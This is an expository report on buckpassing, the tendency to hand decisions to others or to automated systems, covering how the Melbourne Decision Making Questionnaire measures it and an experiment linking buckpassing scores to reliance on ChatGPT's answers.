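# Buckpassing to automated systems: the tendency to hand over decisions and its measurement by questionnaire

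## What buckpassing is and how a questionnaire measures a disposition

Buckpassing is the tendency to leave decisions to someone or something else in order to avoid making them. Psychologists treat it as one way people cope with the stress of a hard choice. Their questionnaires for it mostly cover leaving decisions to other people. But computer programs now rank job applicants, warn of faults and answer questions about money and health, so people can also leave decisions to a machine. There appears to be no validated questionnaire for that kind of buckpassing. The evidence comes from general decision-making scales, questionnaires on related subjects such as trust in machines, and experiments in which people could hand over a decision.

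Suppose two managers, Daniel and Ruth, each have two applicants left for one post, and each lets a program choose which applicant to reject. An observer would see them do the same thing, but their reasons differ. Daniel uses the program because it has predicted job performance better than he has. Ruth has no particular opinion of its accuracy. She uses it because she does not want to be the one who turned somebody down, and without it she would have asked a colleague to choose.

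Both managers delegate, meaning they give a decision away, for whatever reason. They also rely on the program, meaning they act on its output. Reliance can also mean acting on a system's silence, as when a driver does not brake because no alarm has sounded. Daniel behaves this way because he trusts the program. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On their account, beliefs about a system influence trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it, so other causes can also affect it.

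Ruth's behaviour comes from a disposition, which is a tendency that differs between people and shows across many situations. We would expect her to hand over decisions when her family plans a holiday, too. However, *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes buckpassing as a coping pattern that context can shift, and contrasts it with stable personality traits. In the theory the paper draws on, everyone is capable of buckpassing, but some people do it more than others.

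This report uses "automated system" broadly. Lee and See count any technology as automation if it actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes both warning lights and chatbots. People hand over very different tasks to these systems. An alarm takes over noticing, Ruth's program takes over comparing two candidates, and a chatbot can take over the whole decision, including which options to consider.

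One way to tell Ruth from Daniel is to change the decision while keeping the program the same. If the program is equally good at picking people to promote and people to dismiss, someone who goes by accuracy should delegate both decisions equally often, while someone who wants to escape an unpleasant choice should delegate the dismissals. *Blame the Machine* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) reports an experiment of this kind with 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined being a chief information officer who had to forecast the performance of ten employees and could leave the task to an algorithm. For some participants, the forecasts would decide who was promoted, and for others, who was dismissed. Some could also try the algorithm beforehand. Participants tended to delegate dismissals more than promotions, but the effect depended heavily on whether they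 had tested the algorithm and on how much confidence they had in machine and human forecasts. A general reluctance to use the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame. Because nobody really lost a job, the participants may have had less blame to avoid than Ruth has.

The result suggests that trust and avoidance can both influence a single choice. Outside pressure can also influence it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States for *Resume-ing Control*, and many felt compelled to use generative AI because their superiors called for it or applicants were already using it. Counting how often someone delegates is therefore not enough to identify a buckpasser. An experiment like Maasland and Weißmüller's, which varied the task, can help show which kinds of decision invite avoidance, but not which people are prone to it. To find that out, researchers usually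 ask people about themselves.

### From answers to a score

An item is a single statement or question put to the respondent. UBC Sauder's page on the *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, a general questionnaire on how people decide, gives "I prefer to leave decisions to others" as a sample item for buckpassing. The response scale is the set of possible answers, such as five steps from "never true of me" to "always true of me". *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* (Stefana, Damiani and colleagues, 2025), a guideline on building questionnaires, recommends five steps where the answers run from none to a lot, and seven where they run between two opposites such as disagreement and agreement. Scales with two or three steps are less reliable.

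Researchers cannot observe the disposition directly, so they infer it from people's answers. They combine several answers because any single one also depends on incidental things, such as whether the respondent was thinking of a restaurant menu or a divorce. Items scored together form a subscale. For example, a questionnaire with six items on buckpassing and five on putting decisions off has two subscales and gives each person two scores. Stefana and colleagues set three items as the minimum for a subscale.

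Combining items makes sense only if people who agree with one tend to agree with the others. The usual index of this is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* (Alkhadim, 2022) sets out its standardised form, which depends only on k, the number of items, and r, the mean correlation between pairs of items. A correlation is 0 when two sets of answers have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

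α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For a subscale of six items with a mean correlation of 0.42, alpha is (6 × 0.42) / (1 + 5 × 0.42) = 2.52 / 3.10, or 0.81. By the common rule of thumb that Stefana and colleagues report, 0.70 is adequate, 0.80 good and 0.90 excellent, so this subscale would count as good. They also regard the mean correlation as a more direct measure than alpha of how consistent the items are with one another. For a narrow subject they look for a mean correlation of about 0.40 to 0.50, and 0.42 falls within that range.

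### Why a high alpha does not show what the items measure

Part of the trouble comes from the formula, in which alpha rises with the number of items even if their mean correlation stays the same. At a mean correlation of 0.42, three items give an alpha of 0.68 and twelve give 0.90. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, therefore warn against reading a high alpha as proof that the items measure one thing.

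An example Cortina gave more than thirty years ago illustrates the warning. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, repeats it. The example is a scale whose items cover three unrelated subjects, with correlations of 0.30 between items on the same subject and zero between items on different ones. With six items, two for each subject, only three of the fifteen pairs correlate. The mean correlation is 0.06 and alpha is 0.28, low enough to cause concern. With eighteen items, the mean correlation is still only about 0.09, but alpha rises to 0.64, close to the level that passes as adequate, even though the score still combines three unrelated subjects.

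Items that nearly repeat each other also inflate alpha. Alkhadim gave 37 psychology students three items on the wish to outdo fellow students, including "It is important for me to do better than other students" and a very similar one about doing well compared to others in the class. Alpha was 0.90. Alkhadim then used language software to estimate how much the items overlapped in meaning and removed that overlap from the correlations, which lowered alpha to 0.79. (The article's abstract gives 0.66, but the worked calculation yields 0.79.) The exact size of the drop matters little because the sample was small and the correction is new, but a drop is to be expected, since people who are asked the same question three times tend to give the same answer each time. Tavakol and Dennick suspect redundant items when alpha exceeds 0.90.

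A more serious difficulty for buckpassing is that items can agree with one another and still measure something else. The formula uses only the number of items and their correlations, not their content. Six statements saying that programs usually get things right could easily reach 0.81, and Daniel would score high on them. Even an item from an established scale may be ambiguous. Mei and colleagues quote "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" as an example of buckpassing. Ruth would presumably agree with it, but so might Daniel, who simply wants the better decision.

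### Factor analysis and validity

Unlike alpha, factor analysis uses the pattern of correlations between items, not just their average. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers derive the grouping of items from the correlations. Suppose 300 people answer twelve items about letting programs decide. If the six items on escaping blame correlate mainly with each other, and so do the six on accuracy, researchers will probably find two factors, and a single total score would be a mistake. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state the grouping in advance, for example that items 1 to 6 belong to avoidance and items 7 to 12 to accuracy, and test how well it reproduces the correlations, ideally in a fresh sample.

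In either form of factor analysis, researchers name the factors by reading the items, and they can be misled. As Stefana and colleagues point out, negatively worded items ("I do not mind making the final choice") sometimes form a separate factor merely because of their wording.

A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and showing this takes evidence from outside the scale. Convergent validity is evidence that its scores correlate with scores on measures of the same or a related thing. For example, people who score high on a new scale of passing decisions to machines should also tend to score high on an established scale of passing them to other people. Discriminant validity is evidence that the scale measures something existing scales do not. If scores on the new scale correlated almost perfectly with scores for trust in automation, it would be just another trust questionnaire.

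Criterion validity is the extent to which a scale predicts the behaviour or outcome it is meant to predict. A researcher might give the questionnaire to a hundred managers in January and record in June how many rejections each of them had left to the program. Even if the scores predicted the June figures, that result would not separate Ruth from Daniel, since both of them delegate and a trust scale might predict their behaviour just as well. The researcher would also need evidence of incremental validity, which means that adding the scale to other measures improves the prediction. If the researcher first predicts the June figures from trust alone, and adding the buckpassing scores improves the prediction, those scores carry information about delegation that trust does not. Of all these tests, this one bears most directly on whether buckpassing towards machines deserves its own scale.

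### What people know about themselves and what they admit

All of this assumes that the answers are accurate, but Ruth may not know why she defers. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people often cannot report what influenced their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people give a plausible one, which is right when it happens to be the real cause. In one of the experiments, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted towards the position they had argued for. When asked to recall their opinion of a week earlier, they reported the new one and noticed no change. Accuracy is a plausible reason for using a program, so if Nisbett and Wilson are right, Ruth could give it in good faith even if it is not her real reason.

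Later work suggests that people know their own reasons for choosing better than earlier research implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose a hundred times between two homes, or two films, that differed in nine respects, and then say how much each respect had counted. They compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The correlation within each person averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The results for homes are above the range of 0.40 to 0.70 that *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives as typical of earlier research, and the result for films is within it. People who saw someone else's choices judged that person's weights less accurately than the person did, which suggests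 real introspection.

This may not help a buckpassing questionnaire much. Participants were much less accurate about how they had made their choices, such as whether they had used a given short cut. For those reports, the standardised relation between report and model was only 0.22 to 0.27. Deferring to a program is arguably closer to a method of choosing than to a weight on kitchen size. Participants also had no motive to deceive themselves about kitchens, as people might about avoiding responsibility. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the sceptics confuse the decision process, which is the proper object of introspection, with its psychological causes. The distinction may well be sound, but the wish to avoid responsibility looks like one of those causes, so this defence of introspection may not cover it.

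People can also defer without noticing. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed believed they had the final say over whom to hire, while generative AI was defining job qualifications, drafting interview criteria and summarising what candidates had said. Such a recruiter could honestly disagree with the statement "I leave decisions to the program".

Questionnaire scores also depend on candour. Most people would rather not describe themselves as someone who dodges responsibility, and survey researchers call the resulting distortion social desirability bias. Its effect on buckpassing scores is hard to quantify, but a study of AI use suggests how large it might be. *Underreporting of AI use*, a paper by Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, surveyed 338 university students. About 60% reported using AI themselves, while they put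 the figure among their peers at about 90%. Some of that gap could come from students overestimating their peers' use. But when the researchers asked undergraduates to explain it, the students spoke mostly of shame and the fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*.

The bias may run in different directions in different settings. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggested that employees might overstate their use of AI where the employer wants to see it, and Imas agreed that context matters. A manager at such a firm could present avoiding decisions as enthusiasm for the software. Rewording the questions won't necessarily remove the bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of the usual remedies, warns that some of them confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

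## The buckpassing subscale of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire

The best-known measure of buckpassing is a six-item subscale of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which Mann, Burnett, Radford and Ford published in 1997. The questionnaire's four subscales come from conflict theory, Irving Janis and Leon Mann's 1977 account of how people cope with stressful decisions. The theory explains why someone like Ruth would want to give a decision away, and why the questionnaire measures this separately from putting a decision off or panicking over it.

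### Conflict theory

Janis and Mann started from the observation that serious decisions are stressful. People worry about what they could lose by choosing badly. In the theory, as summarised in *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model* (Urieta, Aluja and colleagues, 2021), they also worry about their reputation and self-esteem if the choice goes wrong. How they cope depends on how they answer four questions, though they may not put these into words.

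The first is whether carrying on as before involves serious risks. Someone who sees none carries on, which Janis and Mann called unconflicted adherence. Someone who sees risks then considers whether changing course would be risky too. If the change looks safe, they make it without much thought. This is unconflicted change, which *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes as adopting whichever new course is most obvious or most strongly recommended.

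The stress begins when both staying and changing look risky. The third question is whether there is any hope of finding a better solution. People who have lost hope turn to defensive avoidance, trying to escape the decision instead of working on it. People who still have hope face the fourth question, whether they have enough time to search and think. Those who believe they don't have enough time become hypervigilant, rushing from one option to another and seizing on whatever seems to offer quick relief. Those who believe they have enough can be vigilant, which means looking for alternatives, weighing the drawbacks and risks of each, and checking new information before committing themselves. Janis and Mann considered vigilance the competent pattern and the other four defective.

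Leaving the post empty would overload Ruth's staff, and appointing either applicant means rejecting the other, who may be the better one. If she thinks a second interview would settle the matter and she has a fortnight to arrange it, she will probably be vigilant. If she has to name somebody by five o'clock, she may panic and pick the last person she spoke to. But if she thinks nothing she could learn would make it easier to turn someone down, she will try to avoid making the decision.

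Someone avoiding a difficult decision can procrastinate, pass the buck, or rationalise, which means talking herself into believing that the least objectionable option is a good one. Circumstances limit the choice, since procrastination requires a decision that can wait and buckpassing requires someone else to take it. A colleague may refuse or be on holiday, but a program is available at any hour, which removes one of the usual obstacles to buckpassing.

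Under conflict theory, people can also follow a program without passing the buck. An employee who accepts the program's recommendation because it is the obvious choice, and who sees no risk in accepting it, has no conflict to escape from. This would be unconflicted change, for which the Melbourne questionnaire has no subscale.

### From the Flinders questionnaire to the Melbourne one

Mann had already based the 31-item Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (1982) on the theory. UBC Sauder's *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire (DMQ)* groups procrastination, buckpassing and rationalisation under decision avoidance. Psychology Roots' *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire* lists six scales, including vigilance (six items), hypervigilance (five) and general defensive avoidance (five). Twenty of the 31 items therefore measured some form of avoidance.

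Mann and his co-authors used answers from 2,051 university students in six countries for the revision. *Cross-cultural differences in self-reported decision-making style and confidence* (Mann, 1998) lists 475 students in the United States, 414 in Taiwan, 359 in Japan, 281 in Hong Kong, 262 in Australia and 260 in New Zealand. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis to compare several groupings of the items. According to Filipe and colleagues, one model had two factors, one for vigilance and one for all the other items. Another gave hypervigilance its own factor, presumably because people who panic still make a decision, and kept the avoidant strategies together. A model with a separate factor for each strategy fitted best and became the basis of the new questionnaire.

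The Melbourne version has 22 items. It still has six items on vigilance and five on hypervigilance, but only eleven of the twenty on avoidance: six on buckpassing and five on procrastination. It no longer has the rationalisation and general avoidance scales. Alphas for the four subscales ranged from 0.74 to 0.87.

Psychology Roots gives "I avoid making decisions" as a sample item from the old scale of general defensive avoidance. Because of the merger, the same item belongs to buckpassing in the Melbourne questionnaire, although it does not mention passing anything to anyone.

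### Six items and a score

Respondents answer each of the six items with "not true for me" (0 points), "sometimes true" (1) or "true for me" (2), so buckpassing scores range from 0 to 12. Stefana and colleagues recommend more than three response options. The table paraphrases the items and gives results from Filipe and colleagues, who tested a Portuguese translation on 523 adults. A loading shows how closely an item is related to its factor, with 1 as the maximum. The answers for Ruth and Daniel are invented.

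| Content of the item | Portuguese mean (0–2) | Loading | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to leave decisions to others | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoids making decisions | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Dislikes responsibility for decisions | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Lets the other person decide when either could | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |
| Decides only when forced to | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
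| Prefers better-informed people to decide | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total (0–12)** | **3.78** | | **9** | **3** |

Ruth's score of 9 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the Portuguese average, and Daniel's 3 is slightly below it. In this invented case, the subscale distinguishes between the two managers in a way that counting how often they used the program could not.

Only three of the six items involve another decision maker, though. The other three describe avoiding decisions, disliking responsibility and deciding only under compulsion, which are just as typical of a person who lets letters pile up unopened. Such a person could answer "true for me" to those three items and "not true" to the rest, and score 6, well above average, without handing a decision to anybody. Those three items have the highest loadings, so they form the statistical core of the subscale.

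The items that involve someone else refer to "others", "people" or "the other person". Somebody who asks a chatbot what to do about everything, but would never burden a friend with it, could answer truthfully and score close to zero.

### Translations and comparisons between groups

The six items still correlate with one another in translation, but more strongly in some countries than in others. Alpha was 0.86 in Portugal. Şıngır (2025), in *The relationships between social media use, time management, and decision-making styles*, reports 0.82 for 612 students and young adults in Turkey, and Urieta and colleagues report 0.79 for 1,562 people in Spain. The lowest of these figures, 0.72, comes from 213 people in China whom Yan, Lan and Liu (2026), in *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, tested for a study of heroin dependence. The mean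 correlation between the six items, calculated from alpha, is about 0.50 in Portugal and 0.30 in China. The Chinese figure is below the standard of 0.40 to 0.50 for a narrow subject.

The four-factor structure has mostly held up as well. Urieta and colleagues found it separately in 1,006 members of the public and 556 undergraduates, with every item on its expected factor. *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* (Cardona-Isaza, Montoya-Castilla and Trujillo, 2025) reports a borderline fit among 457 young people in custody in Colombia. Some translations needed changes. *Adaptation and validation of the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire to Brazilian Portuguese* reports the removal of four items after factor analysis and reliability checks. Filipe and colleagues also list the Swedish version among those with an altered structure; *Validity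 and reliability testing of the Swedish version* (2014) describes how it was tested on 735 patients, healthcare workers, students and teachers.

One Chinese version differs more, with 19 items and three subscales (vigilance, buckpassing and hesitation). Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used it in *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences*. Yan, Lan and Liu kept the original four subscales in their Chinese study, so two studies from China that report "MDMQ buckpassing scores" may have used different instruments.

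Buckpassing scores are also hard to compare between groups. Mann found that students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan tended to score higher on buckpassing than students in the three Western countries, while the two groups did not differ in vigilance. This could mean that East Asian students avoid decisions more often. But it may also be polite to let the other person decide when either could, and someone brought up to do so would score higher on buckpassing for being polite.

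Researchers can check for such problems by testing measurement invariance, which means testing whether people with the same underlying disposition give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Filipe and colleagues did this for age in Portugal, where adults aged 18 to 25 averaged 5.01 on buckpassing and older adults 3.13. At the same underlying level, the two age groups answered seven of the 22 items differently. Three of those items are on the buckpassing subscale: disliking responsibility, deciding only when forced to, and preferring better-informed people to decide. A nineteen-year-old, for example, may let better-informed people decide only because most people around them are better informed. The researchers could compare the groups' underlying levels once they allowed for these differences, but the raw totals are not adjusted for them. Comparisons between countries need the same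 check, and translation can introduce further differences.

### Overlap with procrastination and hypervigilance

A more basic objection is that the subscale may not measure anything separate. In the Portuguese sample, buckpassing correlated 0.70 with hypervigilance and 0.69 with procrastination. (The article's list of items has the headings of those two subscales the wrong way round, but with correlations this similar it makes no difference to the argument.) Measurement error normally weakens a correlation, so the underlying tendencies are probably closer still. The standard correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the product of the two alphas:

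corrected r = r / √(α₁ · α₂)

For buckpassing and procrastination, this gives 0.69 / √(0.86 × 0.78), or 0.84. At that level, most people who pass the buck also procrastinate, so it is hard to tell which of the two a score reflects.

Factor analysis gives some support for treating buckpassing as a separate subscale. When Filipe and colleagues forced all 22 items onto a single factor, the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1 and should reach at least 0.90, was only 0.78. With four correlated factors it was 0.94. This difference overstates the evidence for a separate buckpassing factor, because the single factor also had to cover vigilance, which is almost unrelated to the other three subscales and would have spoiled the fit anyway. The 1997 comparison is more relevant, since one of the rejected models kept vigilance separate and merged only the other three subscales. Filipe and colleagues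 also tried a model in which all four factors depend on one general factor, and it fitted as well as the model they chose. Their data are therefore compatible with buckpassing being part of a broader difficulty with decisions.

The overlap is also much smaller elsewhere. In Urieta and colleagues' Spanish sample, which was three times as large, buckpassing correlated 0.46 with procrastination and 0.41 with hypervigilance, or 0.59 and 0.55 when corrected in the same way. The 19-item Chinese version also suggests that buckpassing is distinct from the other two. It has no separate subscales for procrastination and hypervigilance, and the sample item that Peng and colleagues quote for "hesitation" comes from the original hypervigilance subscale, so the translators seem to have merged those two and kept buckpassing as its own subscale.

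If buckpassing is separate, it should also relate differently to other measures, and to some extent it does. Filipe and colleagues used all four subscales, along with age and gender, to predict how confident people were as decision makers. Buckpassing was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of −0.36, compared with −0.26 for hypervigilance and −0.15 for procrastination. Hypervigilance was a stronger predictor of negative feelings when deciding, with a coefficient of 0.42 compared with 0.13 for buckpassing. That fits conflict theory, in which handing over a decision relieves stress and panicking over it increases stress. However, all the answers came from the same people at one sitting, and people who say they avoid decisions can be expected to say they are bad at them too.

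Yan and colleagues compared 70 people recovering from heroin dependence, 69 of their siblings who had never been dependent, and 74 unrelated people. The recovering users and their siblings scored higher than the unrelated group on procrastination. Average buckpassing scores were 4.04 for the recovering users, 3.91 for the siblings and 3.30 for the unrelated group, but these differences were not statistically significant. If the two subscales measured the same thing, one would expect both to differ between the groups, although the low alpha for buckpassing in this sample makes a real difference harder to detect.

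Buckpassing seems to be separable from the traits the other subscales measure, but not independent of them. A correlation between buckpassing scores and using a machine could therefore arise because procrastinators like quick answers, or because anxious people want reassurance. Researchers can rule out these explanations only by including the other subscales in the analysis.

### Avoidance or sensible deference

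A different criticism of the item about better-informed people is that Daniel might agree with it only because he wants the better decision. The Portuguese results suggest that the item partly measures such sensible deference. It had by far the highest average of the six, 0.98 when no other exceeded 0.67, and the lowest loading, 0.54. Squaring that loading gives 0.29, so the buckpassing factor accounts for only 29% of the differences in how people answered the item, compared with 64% for "I avoid making decisions".

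The item about leaving decisions to better-informed people arguably does little harm, since it is only one of six. A person who agrees with it completely and rejects the other five scores 2 out of 12, which is below average. The item also correlates with the others, so people who avoid decisions evidently like better-informed people to make them. Someone else's greater knowledge is a respectable reason for not deciding, and a buckpasser may give it as readily as anyone.

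The reply works for ranking extreme cases, but less well near the middle. The item accounts for 0.98 of the average total of 3.78, about a quarter, and Daniel gets two of his three points from it. It also isn't needed for reliability, which is about 0.86 with or without it when calculated from the published loadings. A researcher interested in avoidance could leave the item out and check whether the results change.

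The check matters more when the decision may go to a machine. If the item were rewritten for automation, it would describe something like a preference for letting better-informed programs decide. Agreement would depend heavily on how good the respondent thinks programs are, so Daniel's opinion of the software would count towards his buckpassing score.

### Does the score predict what people choose?

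In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, Berens and Funke (2020) compared buckpassing scores with choices made in imaginary situations. They recruited 312 participants from German universities, nearly all students. Each read eight versions of one situation, such as choosing between two seminars held at the same time. The versions differed in how attractive the options were, whether a piece of information was missing, and how soon the participant had to decide. In every version the participant could take either option, decide later, or reject both.

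Buckpassing scores barely predicted these choices. They correlated 0.10 with the number of decisions put off and −0.09 with the number of times a participant rejected both options, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Procrastination subscale scores had a slightly stronger correlation, 0.21, with the number of decisions put off.

Participants in these situations had nobody to pass the decision to, so the results do not clearly show a failure of criterion validity, even though Berens and Funke had expected buckpassers to reject both options more often. Someone who wants to pass the buck gains little by deciding next week, and turning down both seminars is itself a decision that the person will have to answer for. Berens and Funke conclude that rejecting both options is probably a sensible response to bad options and has little to do with avoiding responsibility. The weak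 result for deferral counts slightly in favour of the subscale, because a pure measure of buckpassing should not predict procrastination. With 312 participants, though, the observed correlation of 0.10 is consistent with a true correlation from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the study cannot establish that the two subscales differ in this respect.

Participants with higher buckpassing scores found the choices harder (correlation 0.20). They seem to have felt some of the conflict that Janis and Mann describe but, with no one to hand the choice to, decided about as often as everyone else. To test whether they would have handed it over, an experimenter has to provide someone or something to take it, as Mei and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

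### A stable trait or a way of coping

Researchers disagree about how stable a person's buckpassing score is. Yan and colleagues call the questionnaire's decision-making styles "trait-like" and treat them much like personality. Filipe and colleagues think people switch between styles depending on time pressure and other circumstances, sometimes within a single decision, and can learn better ones. They still see the questionnaire as more closely tied to personality than its main alternative, the General Decision Making Style inventory, which treats styles as habits.

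The best evidence for stability would be a retest, in which the same people answer again after some weeks. Berens and Funke cite a correlation of 0.69 over one month for the procrastination subscale, which suggests a fairly stable tendency with room for change. They give no figure for buckpassing, which may differ. Links with personality provide indirect support. In Urieta and colleagues' sample, buckpassing correlated 0.38 with neuroticism, the tendency to experience anxiety and other negative emotions, and −0.22 with extraversion. Such correlations would be hard to explain if buckpassing scores depended only on the week in which people filled in the form, unless a bad week also raised their neuroticism scores.

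That last possibility is plausible. In *Psychiatric disturbance and decision-making*, a study of 39 hospital patients, those with the most severe symptoms reported the most decision avoidance. Severe depression may make people avoid decisions, in which case their scores should fall as they recover. People who avoid decisions may also be more likely to become ill, and a single measurement cannot distinguish the two explanations.

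Behaviour depends heavily on the situation. In Berens and Funke's study, participants put off 24% of decisions when they had plenty of time and 2% when the deadline was close. Stable differences between people accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in deferral. This share is low partly because the study used very different deadlines, and it applies to deferral rather than buckpassing. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that a general questionnaire can predict any one decision.

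The two views can be reconciled. In conflict theory, a person avoids a decision after losing hope of finding a good solution, and people may well differ in how quickly they lose it. Ruth might give up at the first sign of an awkward choice, while a more confident manager might give up only when she has to dismiss a friend. Both would then pass the buck more often in a bad year than in a good one, but Ruth would do it more often than the other manager in either year.

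Researchers could test this by giving the six items to the same managers in a quiet month and again during a round of redundancies. If all their scores rose by about two points, stress would clearly affect the scores, but the managers' ranking would stay the same, and a score from January could still help predict who leaves decisions to the program in June. If the ranking changed as well, researchers would have to measure buckpassing close to the time of the decision they wanted to explain.

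## An experiment on buckpassing scores and the use of ChatGPT's answers

Mei and colleagues appear to have run the only experiment that compares scores on the Melbourne buckpassing subscale with how people use an AI. They released their paper in May 2025, revised it in January 2026, and have also published the study in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. They conclude that buckpassers are more likely to look at an AI's answer, rely on it more, and are more susceptible to its mistakes. Their data give modest support to the first two claims and very little to the third.

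### Ten statements about food

Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited volunteers on an online platform with the question "What is your decision-making style?" In return, the volunteers learned their scores and how well they had done on the task. Of the 917 people who took part, the researchers excluded 107, mostly for not finishing, having taken part before, or taking an implausibly short or long time. The remaining 810 came from 69 countries, with 44% from the United States. Their ages ranged from 12 to 90 and averaged 31.

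Participants judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths, including the myth "Pregnant women should be eating for two". They imagined that their manager wanted a nutrition pamphlet for an organisation that works on children's health. For each statement, they could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's decision. After seeing it, they could choose "fact" or "myth" themselves, press a button to use the AI's decision, or open a short explanation first. Participants read in the instructions that the AI might be wrong and that using it was up to them.

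Six of the ten AI answers were right and four were wrong. Participants saw text that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT in July 2023 and did not chat with it themselves. ChatGPT had made three mistakes on the full list of 30 statements, so the researchers reversed six more of its answers and had it write arguments for the false side. This let them observe how people respond to bad advice, but it also made the AI wrong 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the real ChatGPT of 2023. Participants averaged seven correct answers, one more than they would have got by adopting every AI answer.

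Participants also answered 17 items on buckpassing, vigilance and hypervigilance from the Melbourne questionnaire, ten before the food task and seven after it. The researchers left out procrastination because testing predictions about it would have meant giving people potentially unlimited time. Buckpassing scores averaged 4.56 out of 12, with a standard deviation of 3.03 and an alpha of 0.81, much as in earlier studies.

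### Three predictions

The researchers registered their study plan in advance. They predicted that people with higher buckpassing scores would look at the AI's decision more often, spend less time on its explanations, and report relying on it more. They recorded clicks to measure how often participants looked at the decision. To measure time spent on explanations, they timed how long participants took to answer after opening one, which includes thinking as well as reading. At the end, they asked participants how much they had relied on the AI in judging the statements, with five possible answers.

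All three results were in the predicted direction. The table shows the change for one extra point on the buckpassing subscale, and the change across two standard deviations (6.06 points) calculated from it.

| Outcome | Per point | Across two standard deviations | Low and high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the AI's decision | Coefficient of 0.062 | Odds 1.46 times as high | 25% and 33% of statements |
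| Time on an explanation | 0.4 seconds less | 2.4 seconds less | |
| Reported reliance | Odds 9% higher | Odds 1.69 times as high | 12% and 20% chose one of the top two answers |

Low scorers are people more than one standard deviation below the average, which here means 0 or 1. High scorers are more than one standard deviation above it, which means 8 or more. Ruth, with her invented score of 9, would be a high scorer, while Daniel, with a 3, would be in the large middle group.

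The coefficient of 0.062 needs converting before it means much. It comes from a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability of looking divided by the probability of not looking, so a person who looks at 25% of the answers has odds of 25/75, or 0.33. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e^0.062, or about 1.06. For two standard deviations the calculation is:

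e^(0.062 × 6.06) = e^0.376 ≈ 1.46

The observed percentages give a similar figure. High scorers had odds of 33/67, or 0.49, which is 1.48 times the low scorers' 0.33. This observed ratio should match the regression estimate only roughly. The groups are at least seven points apart, not 6.06, which makes the observed ratio larger. But the regression estimates the odds for an individual, and averaging over different individuals makes the observed ratio smaller.

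### How large the difference is

Mei and colleagues describe the difference in looking as small to medium. Over ten statements, high scorers looked at about 3.3 AI decisions and low scorers at about 2.5, so even these extreme groups differed by less than one click. Participants varied far more for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, or about 2.6 decisions out of ten. These figures suggest a correlation of about 0.1 between a person's buckpassing score and how often they looked. That is no higher than the correlation Berens and Funke found between buckpassing and putting decisions off, in a study where participants had nobody to pass a decision to.

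The regression gives the same impression. The three decision-pattern scores together explain 0.6% of the variance in looking. The share rises to 47% when the model also allows each participant and each statement to have its own tendency, so people differ consistently in how often they consult the AI. The scores can be expected to explain little of a single click, since whether someone looks up a claim about coconut oil depends largely on what they know about it. But the scores also capture very little of the consistent differences between people, and a disposition that shows across many situations should account for a good part of those.

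The researchers reply that a small difference can matter a great deal when people use AI often. If a person made twenty such decisions a day, eight percentage points would come to about 580 extra consultations a year. The point about frequency is fair, but the experiment took about nine minutes, so it cannot show whether the gap persists, widens or disappears as people get used to a system.

### Age, knowledge and opinion of AI

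The result for looking also becomes less certain when the researchers control for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. The coefficient falls from 0.062 to 0.048, with a p-value of 0.06. If buckpassing had no relation to looking, a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time, slightly more than the customary limit of 5%.

Readers who skim the tables could overestimate the evidence, because the main regression tables use one star for a p-value below 0.1 and two stars for a p-value below 0.05. Many psychologists use one star for 0.05, as the researchers do in an appendix table of correlations. The two stars beside 0.062 are therefore equivalent to the usual single star.

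Still, the controls reduced the coefficient by only about a quarter, which does not show that the effect disappeared. A difference of two standard deviations now corresponds to odds 1.34 times as high, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.99 to 1.80. That range includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original estimate.

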